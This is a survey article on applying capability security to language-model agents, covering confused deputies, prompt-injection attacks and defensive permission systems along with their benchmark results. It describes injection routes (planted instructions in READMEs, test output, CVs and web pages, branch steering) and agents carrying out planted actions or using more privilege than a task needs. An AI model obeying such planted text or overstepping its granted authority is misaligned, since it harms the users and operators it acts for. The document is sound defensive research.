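# Limits of applying capability security to language-model agents

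## What capability security is and why it was proposed for AI agents

Capability security controls what the programs in a computer system can do. A program can act on a file, a network connection or another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and permits a specific use of it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn set out the idea in 1966, and operating systems such as KeyKOS used it in the 1980s. In the past two years or so, security researchers have proposed using it to secure AI agents, which are language models that read text from many sources and operate software on a user's behalf.

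Much of the argument for capabilities goes back to one incident with a compiler.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and kept them in a file in SYSX. To let it update that file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the billing records.

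One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but when the compiler asked to open it, the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to edit the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the staff granted the licence.

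According to Hardy, the compiler ran with permissions from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two. They soon found that some applications needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred fix replaces file names with capabilities. The compiler starts with a capability to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output passes in a capability to the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. Customers have no capability to the billing file, so they cannot pass one in, and knowing the file's name no longer lets them direct output to it.

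### The terms, and one property

Designation is identifying the particular thing an action applies to. Authority is the set of effects a program can cause with its permissions, including effects it causes through other programs. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes authority from permission. Hardy's story shows why the distinction matters, because the customer had no permission on the billing file but could destroy it by using their permission to run the compiler.

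Ambient authority means permissions that apply to everything a program does, so that naming a resource is enough to act on it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone it deems worthy. A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its permissions for them when they lack those permissions themselves. Least privilege, a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), holds that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

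What separates Hardy's repair from a longer list of checks is a property that Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority". In a system with this property, a program cannot so much as refer to a resource unless it may also use it. Two Unix commands in Miller and Shapiro make the difference concrete. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` hands the copying program two strings. The program has to turn those strings into files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might conceivably name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but here the shell opens both files first and hands them over already open. The `cat` program could do this job with access to those two files and nothing else. (On an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all of the user's permissions, which is Miller and Shapiro's complaint.)

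Even for ordinary programs, capabilities do not guarantee freedom from confused-deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the target, as Tymshare's customer did, but not every attack in which the designation is implicit. The paper also identifies restrictions on programs under which capabilities would suffice, but those restrictions make a language useless for almost all practical purposes.

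Capability security does not depend on trusting the program. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save to one file. On a normal computer, it can also read all of the user's email and sell it. Capability systems aim to contain such a program, whether it is hostile or merely buggy. They do this by allowing one program to pass a capability to another only if it already holds both that capability and a connection to the recipient. A group of programs with no connection to the outside therefore cannot acquire one. That a language model is unreliable, or that an attacker may be steering it, is no objection to capability security, because its designers assumed the same of ordinary programs like Solitaire.

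### Why an agent looks like the compiler

A tool-using agent is a language model plus surrounding software, often called a harness. The model produces a tool call, which is the name of a tool and arguments such as a file path or a payment recipient. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. Some of that text comes from strangers, through web pages, emails or comments in source code. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model treats as an instruction, against the user's wishes.

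Language-model agents closely resemble the Tymshare case. The harness has the user's privileges, while the model chooses the names on which those privileges act (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, *Authority Is Not a String*, 2026). Those names are strings, as the customer's file name was, and anyone whose text reaches the model can influence them. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the software-security company Semgrep, describes an agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command shell. The agent has the combined authority of all four, so a sentence planted in an email can lead to a shell command.

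An attacker does not need to plant anything. According to Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's support assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts and then requesting password resets. The assistant had permission to change recovery addresses. A separate component was supposed to verify that the address belonged to the account, but that check never ran.

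Agents are commonly restricted by limiting which tools the model can see, which leaves this gap open. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, to see what happens between the model's output and the action. All three limit the tools on offer, but by default none checks whether the operator would allow a particular call with its particular arguments. Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting the tools on offer "capability gating", which uses "capability" more loosely than Hardy does. The toolkits often check that arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a merchant's. In a demonstration with a mocked payment system, LangChain's normal path carried out a call redirecting payouts to an attacker's account. A small program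 placed in front of the tools, holding the operator's list of verified accounts, refused the identical call.

Showing a model a refund tool is a separate decision from authorising it to refund a specific amount to a specific account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents further, into five questions: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the tool receives, how much of the output goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits.

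### The case for capabilities

Proponents of capability security argue that the decision to allow an action should be made outside the model. Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or running a classifier over incoming text, lowers the odds of a successful attack, but either can miss text that an attacker wrote to evade it. In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) argue that agents merge proposing an action with authorising it, two steps that other secure systems keep apart. They propose treating every tool call as an untrusted request. Software outside the model checks the request against a policy and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action on that resource. In their banking example, the token for sending money lasts thirty seconds and works once. The same check applies whether the call results from an injected instruction, a backdoor in the model's weights or a plain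 mistake.

Capability security has performed well in tests. Suresh and Gao report no successful attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on about two thousand attacked tasks from two standard benchmarks, though each figure comes from a single run. Bouras and colleagues tested a coding agent on five small repair jobs, with instructions planted in the project's files and test output. With no restrictions, the agent carried out the planted action in 47 of 75 runs. A fixed list of forbidden operations lowered the count only to 46, because the planted actions were ordinary things to do in a code project. A policy written for the task but shared by all the sub-agents lowered it to 33. Their own system, CapScope, gives each sub-agent its own permissions, so that the one running the tests cannot edit source code. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, but the action went through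 in only 3. The agent completed 68 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 with no restrictions, and took about twice as long.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original idea. Its agent writes short programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which capabilities a piece of code uses, and the compiler rejects any program that would leak secret data. Code may transform a secret document, for example, but only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't send data anywhere. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model may be actively cooperating with an attacker. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the protection, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, leaked secrets in 8 of 11 trials where the user's own prompt asked for them. Compared with agents making ordinary tool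 calls, the protected agents did slightly better on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on a software-repair benchmark (41.7% against 43.3%).

These systems borrow different parts of capability security. Bouras and colleagues state that theirs is not an object-capability system, in which programs hold and pass references. The model still writes names as strings, and the harness looks them up in a table. In AgentCap, the model names the action and the resource before any token exists. Both designs enforce least privilege at a finer grain than most agents do now, but they still separate designation (naming a resource) from authority (permission to use it). Hardy blamed this separation for the loss of the billing file. A token for a payment does not help if an attacker supplied the recipient, so Suresh and Gao added a check on where each sensitive argument came from.

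Proponents of capability security do not promise a complete defence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls least privilege a necessary component that needs other layers of defence, and Bouras and colleagues note that an injection can still misuse any permissions legitimately held by the agent that reads it.

### Four assumptions

Extending capability security from compilers to agents assumes four things: the request identifies definite objects, somebody can decide beforehand what authority is needed, the holder of a permission uses it for its intended purpose, and granting permissions takes little of the user's attention. No single work in this literature lists these assumptions. They are a reconstruction from Hardy's repair and the definitions above.

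The Tymshare customer wanted output in one particular file and could hand over a reference to it, much as the shell opens two files before `cat` starts. A person who asks an agent to sort out next month's travel bookings hands over no references. The request still has to be turned into particular bookings, accounts and payees, and in most designs a language model does this.

Setting authority in advance was also easier for a compiler, which does the same job every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a traditional security policy governs a static piece of code, whereas an agent has no app or app developer, so its policy has to change with the task. CapScope predicts the permissions a job will need from the request and a list of file names, before the agent reads any file. In two of its seven failed runs, the prediction left out permission to edit the source code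 that needed repair.

The assumption about purpose appears as a condition in the capability literature itself. Miller and colleagues write that a compiler with separate keys for billing and debugging cannot become a confused deputy as long as it uses each key for its intended purpose. A careful programmer can build this into the compiler once, and others can inspect the code afterwards. But a language model chooses which permissions to use based on everything it has just read, including the attacker's text, and some critics conclude that nobody can prevent it from becoming a confused deputy.

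The older designs required almost no extra attention from users to grant access. When a user types `> bar.txt`, the same keystrokes specify where the output should go and give the program access to the file. An agent that pauses to ask whether it may run a command separates the permission from the request, so approving becomes an extra task. Odersky and colleagues count such confirmations among the defences that wear users out and that users tend to ignore.

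## Working out what authority a plain-language request grants

To attach a file to an email, a user clicks on it in a file picker, and the mail program receives that file. The click both selects the file and grants access to it, so nobody has to work out what the user meant to permit.

Given a request such as "send the report to everyone who was at the meeting", the model has to choose one document and a few addresses. Software such as CapScope or AgentCap can then check whether the policy allows that file to go to each address, but it can't check whether the user meant that file unless somebody has already worked out what the request covers.

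### Issue 745

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues work through a request to an agent that operates a web browser, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a numbered thread about a bug or a piece of work. The request implies a policy that allows the agent to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and forbids it to touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

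Even this policy takes some interpretation. GitLab numbers issues separately within each project, so "745" identifies a thread only if the agent knows the project. A helpful colleague might take "we're done" as a hint to close the issue too, which the three-part policy forbids.

The user's next message is "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent still needs to read the issue but no longer needs the comment box, so the old policy now allows too much. The agent has also opened a page that other people can write on, so its context (the text the model is working from) may contain an attacker's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one secure option as wiping the context and predicting a new policy from the new message, but the agent then loses whatever it had learned. They consider it an open research problem to change the policy safely while keeping the context. They suggest policy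 languages precise enough for software to calculate how each addition changes the agent's total privilege.

A designer could also keep the context and show the policy-writing component only the user's own messages. That would work here, because the second message repeats the number, but not for "now do the same for the issue it depends on", because that issue's number appears only on a page that strangers can edit. *Progent* (2025), a system in which a model writes a policy for each request, takes later information into account by asking a model whether a tool call's result could require changes to the policy. According to Bouras and colleagues, Progent narrows its policy automatically but needs approval to widen it.

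### No program and no developer

Android's makers define a list of permissions, and each app's developer chooses from it. The app does a fixed set of jobs, so the developer knows what it needs, and anyone with the code can check whether a torch app needs the contact list. An agent has no such app or developer behind it, and the only statement of purpose is the user's sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that there is also no fixed code to analyse beforehand, because the model puts together a new series of actions for each request.

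CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, have the model write code for the task before any of it runs, so standard analysis can trace what the code would do with which data. The Scala agent of Odersky and colleagues is similar. These designs are a good answer to the argument that an agent has no program to analyze, as long as the model can settle the plan before it reads anything from outside.

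The authority a task needs often can't be worked out from the request alone. An agent summarising issue 745 may discover that it depends on another issue, which the user never mentioned but a good summary would cover. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that prompt injection works the same way, because text the agent reads during the task changes what it does. They separate the welcome cases from the harmful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Users want agents to pick up instructions as they go, because otherwise they would have to write out every step in the first message. Agents also need to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool.

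Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts that a page loads from other sites, and they largely control it. Each script comes from an explicit address, the site's owner lists the sources the page may load from, and the browser limits what the scripts can access. For an agent, the origin of an instruction is much harder to establish, and nobody has the site owner's role of listing permitted sources. A policy based only on the user's request will therefore forbid some actions the user would have welcomed.

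### Clicks and web requests

A policy also has to refer to something that software can observe. Browser agents act by clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule that allows clicks at one point on the screen and forbids them elsewhere means little, because a click there may open an email on one page and delete it on the next. Rules about navigation are not much better. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from going directly to Hacker News searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

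Meng and colleagues' solution, ceLLMate, checks web requests. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser normally has to send a request to the site's server before anything in the user's account changes, and these requests have stable meanings. For example, adding a login key to a GitLab account sends a particular type of request to a particular address. A site's developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that maps requests to named actions such as "place order". The developers or another trusted party also write a menu of permissions built from those actions. A model reads the user's request and selects the smallest set of permissions sufficient for it, the user confirms the selection, and the browser enforces it.

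This arrangement partly makes up for the missing developer, because the people who built the site know what its functions do. The model only has to choose from a list of permissions. On 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, Meng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each selected exactly the right permissions more than 94% of the time in every category. The mistakes included both granting unneeded permissions and omitting needed ones. When asked to create a wishlist and add a sofa costing less than $300, a model granted permission to fill the shopping cart but not to add to the wishlist. When asked to create a board and then rename it, a model left out permission to rename it.

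Meng and colleagues also tested a request to comment "we are working on it" on a GitLab issue, much like the request about issue 745. They simulated a completely hijacked agent with scripts for 12 attacks, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. It had selected permissions to read and write GitLab issues. Those permissions are still broader than the three-part policy, which covers a single issue.

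The 94% figure depends on clear requests. Meng and colleagues revised the original benchmark tasks, some of which lacked realistic limits or named websites unnaturally. Their system rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the request names no shop. They reply that a human security expert might also struggle to choose permissions for a vague request. That is fair, but a user who has to name the shop is doing part of the designation they wanted from the agent.

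### Treating the sentence as the grant

A more ambitious approach treats the user's sentence itself as the grant of authority. OAuth, the standard that websites use to let other programs act on a user's account, grants permission for types of action, so an agent told to send Bob $100 receives permission to make transfers in general. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose granting permission for the exact operation instead. The user signs the text of the task, and every website involved receives a copy. A model at each website translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to derive a rule for the calls the site should expect.

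Suppose the task is to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit-card balance from a Chase account. Chase's rule requires the payment to go to Citi and to equal a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't invent one. If the balance is $1,200, a $300 payment to Citi goes through, but a $301 payment, or a payment to anyone else, triggers a question to the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks on agents. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing a recipient, and the system stopped every one. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without prompting the user. The other 29 left out a necessary detail or referred to something stored elsewhere. After they rewrote those 29, all 100 ran.

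Before it was rewritten, one task was to invite "our new colleague" to Slack, a workplace chat service, and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. The new version gives her name, her email address and the two channels. Sharma and colleagues regard ambiguity as a separate problem, and their criticism of OAuth holds, because OAuth grants too much authority even when the request is exact. But working out what a plain-language request permits requires resolving the ambiguity, which in this example means reading Bob's message. In a real deployment, the agent would read it and propose the new wording, and the user would have to notice if the message had supplied the wrong address.

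A description can also be mistaken for a designation. In another task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The system's derived rule searches the ten most recent transactions for an incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund to its sender. Two authors checked all the rules by hand and judged them faithful to the tasks. But this rule does not check whether the sender is the friend, and it takes the first match, so a stranger who had also just sent 10.00 could receive the refund.

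### The granted set and the needed set

Least privilege means that a policy allows exactly the actions that the task turns out to require. A policy can go wrong by allowing actions that the task does not need, or by blocking actions that it does need.

Permissions that a task doesn't need give an attacker more ways to do harm. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes an email agent that only has to summarise a message. If it can also send, forward and delete mail while it reads an attacker's text, the user's protection depends on the model refusing to do what the text asks. An agent that lacks permissions it needs can fail to finish its work, as happened with the two repairs that CapScope lost.

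Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, found that models often write policies that are too strict in some places and too permissive in others, so adjusting overall strictness would not fix both errors. They asked models which files each of 120 realistic terminal tasks would need to read, write or execute, then compared the answers with labels that people had reviewed. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning did not help, and mostly made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Results improved when a model first simulated the task to produce a broad policy and then audited each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it lowered attack success for every model tested.

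Observing which privileges agents use is also an unreliable way to find the set a task needs, because agents often use more than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have sufficed.

The authority an agent needs also changes during a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` through to `src/serialization.py`. At the start, the agent needs only the first file and its tests. It needs the second file partway through, but no longer needs it once the tests pass. Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, grants access to the second file when the agent requests it and withdraws access when that part of the job is over. Portico refused all ten attempts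 to reuse an expired permission, while a version that made the same grants but never revoked them allowed all ten.

Portico can do this because a written contract for the task lists the second file in advance as something the agent may need. The agent can request only what the contract anticipates. Santos-Grueiro states that the guarantees are relative to this contract, and that any gap between what it permits and what the task justifies depends on the contract's quality.

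### What tight permissions cost in AgentCap

Suresh and Gao measured both attack success and task completion for AgentCap. They used the full AgentDojo benchmark, which has 949 cases with planted instructions and 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They also used the 1,054 attacked cases in the InjecAgent benchmark and built 51 clean cases from its 17 distinct user tasks.

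The researchers wrote one policy for each AgentDojo domain. Each policy lists the purposes for which the agent may use each tool, the permissions it must already hold before getting another, the pairs of permissions it may not hold together, and the arguments whose values need support from a trusted source. Under the banking policy, for example, an agent can get a token for sending money only if it already holds one for checking the balance, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text.

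| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Fall in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
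| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Attacks fell sharply in every row, although some of the remaining attacks with GPT-4o went through gaps in the policies. The losses on clean tasks are harder to interpret because they come from single runs on small samples. They are about three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and about six and three out of 51 on InjecAgent. A difference of three tasks could easily disappear in another run.

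The policy writers also had descriptions of the user tasks in advance, which most deployments lack. They wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool definitions and the benchmark's task descriptions, and froze them before the test. For InjecAgent they also had a table matching each user task to its legitimate tool, which comes close to being told what authority each task needs. A bank that deploys an agent knows its tools but has to guess what customers will ask for.

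The same advantage affects the comparison with Progent. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of the clean AgentDojo tasks and Progent completed 68.04%, a difference of ten tasks. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often limited arguments to values that the model had anticipated from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. Progent's model had to work out from one request what the agent should be allowed to do. For AgentCap, Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for a whole domain with the list of tasks in front of them, and relied on a check of where arguments came from to tie each call to the user's request. The ten-task gap is decent evidence that policies written by a model for each request are brittle, but weaker evidence of how AgentCap would do on requests that Suresh and Gao had not seen.

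People make mistakes in policies too. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions before deployment. It found two conflicting rules in a customer-service policy that made it impossible to delete a customer. Suresh and Gao corrected a similar fault in the banking policy. Software can find such errors without information about what any particular user wants.

Suresh and Gao accept losing some tasks in exchange for a system that refuses when in doubt. The system records each refusal and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try a permitted route. This argument is persuasive for an agent that handles payments. On AgentDojo, attacks on the unprotected GPT-5.4 succeeded a third of the time, and many businesses would give up seven tasks in 97 to stop them. The table further supports their argument, since under attack the protected agents completed about as many AgentDojo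 tasks as the unprotected ones. On InjecAgent, however, the protected agents completed fewer tasks with or without an attack. An agent that rarely meets an attacker and mostly does low-stakes work would lose tasks every day for little benefit.

How much usefulness an agent would lose on less tidy work is unknown. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise existing benchmarks because their user tasks are too simple and rarely make the agent change its plan as it learns more, and because they lack helpful instructions from third parties. Leaving out helpful instructions favours strict policies, since an agent then loses nothing by ignoring third parties. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and it includes third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. Suresh and Gao did not test AgentCap on it. Meng and colleagues say that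 ceLLMate so far handles only single requests, so it does not yet support follow-ups, such as when a user comments on issue 745 and then wants a summary.

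## Manipulation of a model that stays within its permissions

Hardy's repaired compiler uses each permission for its intended purpose because its code determines which permission to use. A language model, however, makes that choice after reading text that an attacker may have written.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore treats the model as an untrusted parser and planner, and uses fixed rules outside the model to decide which calls go through. This protects the user from calls that the rules forbid. If the attacker wants a call that the rules allow, the outcome depends on how the model interprets the text, and interpreting text is the job the user gave it.

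### The NCSC's judgement

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (piece of text) from a single sequence that can contain both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give less weight to any instructions in it, but both are attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

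David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises designers to plan for attacks that succeed. Designers should assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool it has, and should limit the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

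Language models may not be inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from how models work and how much from how developers train them. The advice is the same either way because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable check lets through.

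The example in the NCSC article is harder for deterministic safeguards to handle than the article suggests. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model is permitted to read the CV and give it any score, so even a perfectly working capability system would not block the attack.

### Wrong objects, poisoned arguments and false answers

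Manipulation within granted authority means influencing a model so that it does harm using only actions its policy allows. It takes three forms.

An attacker may steer the model to the wrong object among those it is permitted to use. *Progent* gives the example of tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options, and places such attacks outside its scope because they stay within least privilege. Signing the user's request does not prevent this either. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent works under a signed mandate. In 10 of them, the mandate can differ from what the user intended even though every signature is valid.

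A call with a poisoned argument goes to the right place but carries something the attacker chose. For example, an agent might email the right colleague a message containing a phishing link.

A false answer or summary, such as the inflated CV score, needs no tool call at all. The harm comes when somebody believes it.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not be enough to stop these attacks. A model could ignore every instruction in a CV and still give a high score because the candidate invented a degree. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) treats data injection and prompt injection as separate attacks and notes that every token a model reads can affect its output.

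The strictest available guarantee shows why some of this influence has to remain. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a property called noninterference, under which changing the untrusted input cannot change any value that the system labels as trusted. If a score depends on the job requirements $r$ and an untrusted CV $d$, noninterference requires

$$\text{score}(r, d) = \text{score}(r, d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'.$$

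Every candidate would then receive the same score. A useful score has to depend on the CV, so the candidate must have some influence over the score.

Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that got past AgentCap with GPT-4o into three groups, but do not report how many fell into each. Some aimed only to falsify the agent's written answer. Others put the attacker's value into a tool-call argument that the policy did not protect. The rest reached a protected argument through a data field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted. Better policies could stop the second and third groups, but no policy on tool calls could stop the first. No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4, and since AgentCap does not check written answers, the newer model probably resisted the first group by itself.

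### CapScope's 300 runs

The most direct defense is to withhold useful permissions from whichever agent reads the attacker's text. CapScope does this by giving each sub-agent its own permissions. In CapScope, a capability is a pair $(e, \varphi)$, where $e$ is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing) and $\varphi$ is a test on the arguments. The pair allows a call only if it has effect $e$ and its arguments pass $\varphi$. For example, a pair might allow writing to any path under `src/`.

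The permissions predicted at the start of a job set an upper limit. When the main agent, called the orchestrator, delegates a subtask, the harness grants only permissions within that limit. The model cannot edit the stored permissions.

In each of five repair jobs, Bouras and colleagues had an orchestrator delegate to a runner that ran the tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that reran the tests. For each run, they planted an instruction in the README, a file of instructions for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do a plausible piece of maintenance that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's utilities. They ran each combination of four permission schemes, five jobs and five hiding places three times, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

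| Permission scheme | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy fitted to the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The policy fitted to the task still let 33 attacks through because all the agents shared it. The patcher needs permission to write source code, so the runner, which reads the poisoned test output, has that permission too. Removing it from the shared policy would stop the attack but also prevent the patcher from making the repair.

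All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through the file of instructions for agents, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways such attacks succeed. A grant can be wider than the subtask needs, covering a whole directory when one file would do. The planted text can also influence how the orchestrator, which hands out permissions, describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wanted. The harness then correctly enforces a grant that should not have been made.

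CapScope lost no more repairs than the shared policy, but its runs took longer. Five of them hit the 15-minute limit, which pulled the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. Some of the extra time went on failed attacks. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it did so more than once. Three of the seven failed repairs had passing tests but ran out of time. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit but it never reached the patcher, a direct result of dividing the work.

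These results are strong evidence that separate permissions stop actions the reading agent does not need to take. They are much weaker evidence about manipulation within granted authority, because the repair never required the planted actions. An attacker who wanted the patcher to write a subtly wrong fix in the file it was repairing would need no extra permission, and the experiment did not include such attacks. CapScope also allows the runner to execute the project's tests, which can run any code the project contains, so Bouras and colleagues recommend running them in a separate sandbox.

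### Separating the planner from the reader

A stricter division gives the planning to a model that never sees untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that most such designs have a privileged agent that chooses actions and a quarantined agent that handles untrusted data. No data flows from the quarantined agent to the privileged one, so a planted instruction can't replace the user's task.

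For agents that operate a screen, though, the plan has to allow for things the planner cannot see yet. Suppose the plan is to buy an item if the displayed price is at most $50. An attacker who can make the page display a false price can trigger the purchase without planting any instruction. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They found that plans for operating a computer need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo tasks, which gives an attacker many more branches to exploit. In the multi-agent design of *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can still steer execution among the plan's branches.

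*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection an agent gains from separating its planner from its reader. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with the separation. Before the agent reads anything, COBRA, the paper's own system, also fixes which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the paper's benchmark.

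The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that point, so that zero shows that COBRA enforces its limits but does not measure what an attacker can achieve within them. Zingrillo and colleagues describe some of the gaps. If a shop's checkout request lists only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could imitate it. COBRA also cannot judge whether a comment posted to the right place is offensive.

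Planning without seeing the screen reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. With Sonnet-5 both planning and reading the screen, COBRA completed 140 of 361 computer tasks, compared with 184 for the same model working as an ordinary agent. A weaker screen-reading model completed 133 tasks under COBRA and 85 alone, but under COBRA GPT-5 did the planning.

### Checking where arguments came from

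Another response is to let one agent read untrusted text and use tools, but restrict which parts of a tool call that text may fill. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role and a minimum level of trust, and tracks the source of every value. A value made from several sources gets the lowest trust level among them, so an attacker's address stays untrusted even after passing through other tools.

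With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, an undefended agent resisted 24 of 27 planted tasks and completed 58 of 97 ordinary ones. With PACT, it resisted all 27 but completed only 45. CaMeL, which separates the planner from the reader, also resisted all 27 and completed 30. PACT is clearly the better of the two defences, although 13 ordinary tasks are a lot to lose for stopping three attacks unless those attacks are serious. Part of the loss comes from mislabelling. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling correctly identified a value's source 77.4% of the time.

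An agent can also take the wrong value from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes an agent asked to send a summary to "my manager". The agent mistakenly takes the legal team's address from the company directory, and a provenance check accepts it because the directory is trusted. In 50 tests of this kind, provenance checks alone accepted every wrong value. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with a record of what the user asked for, and it blocked all 50.

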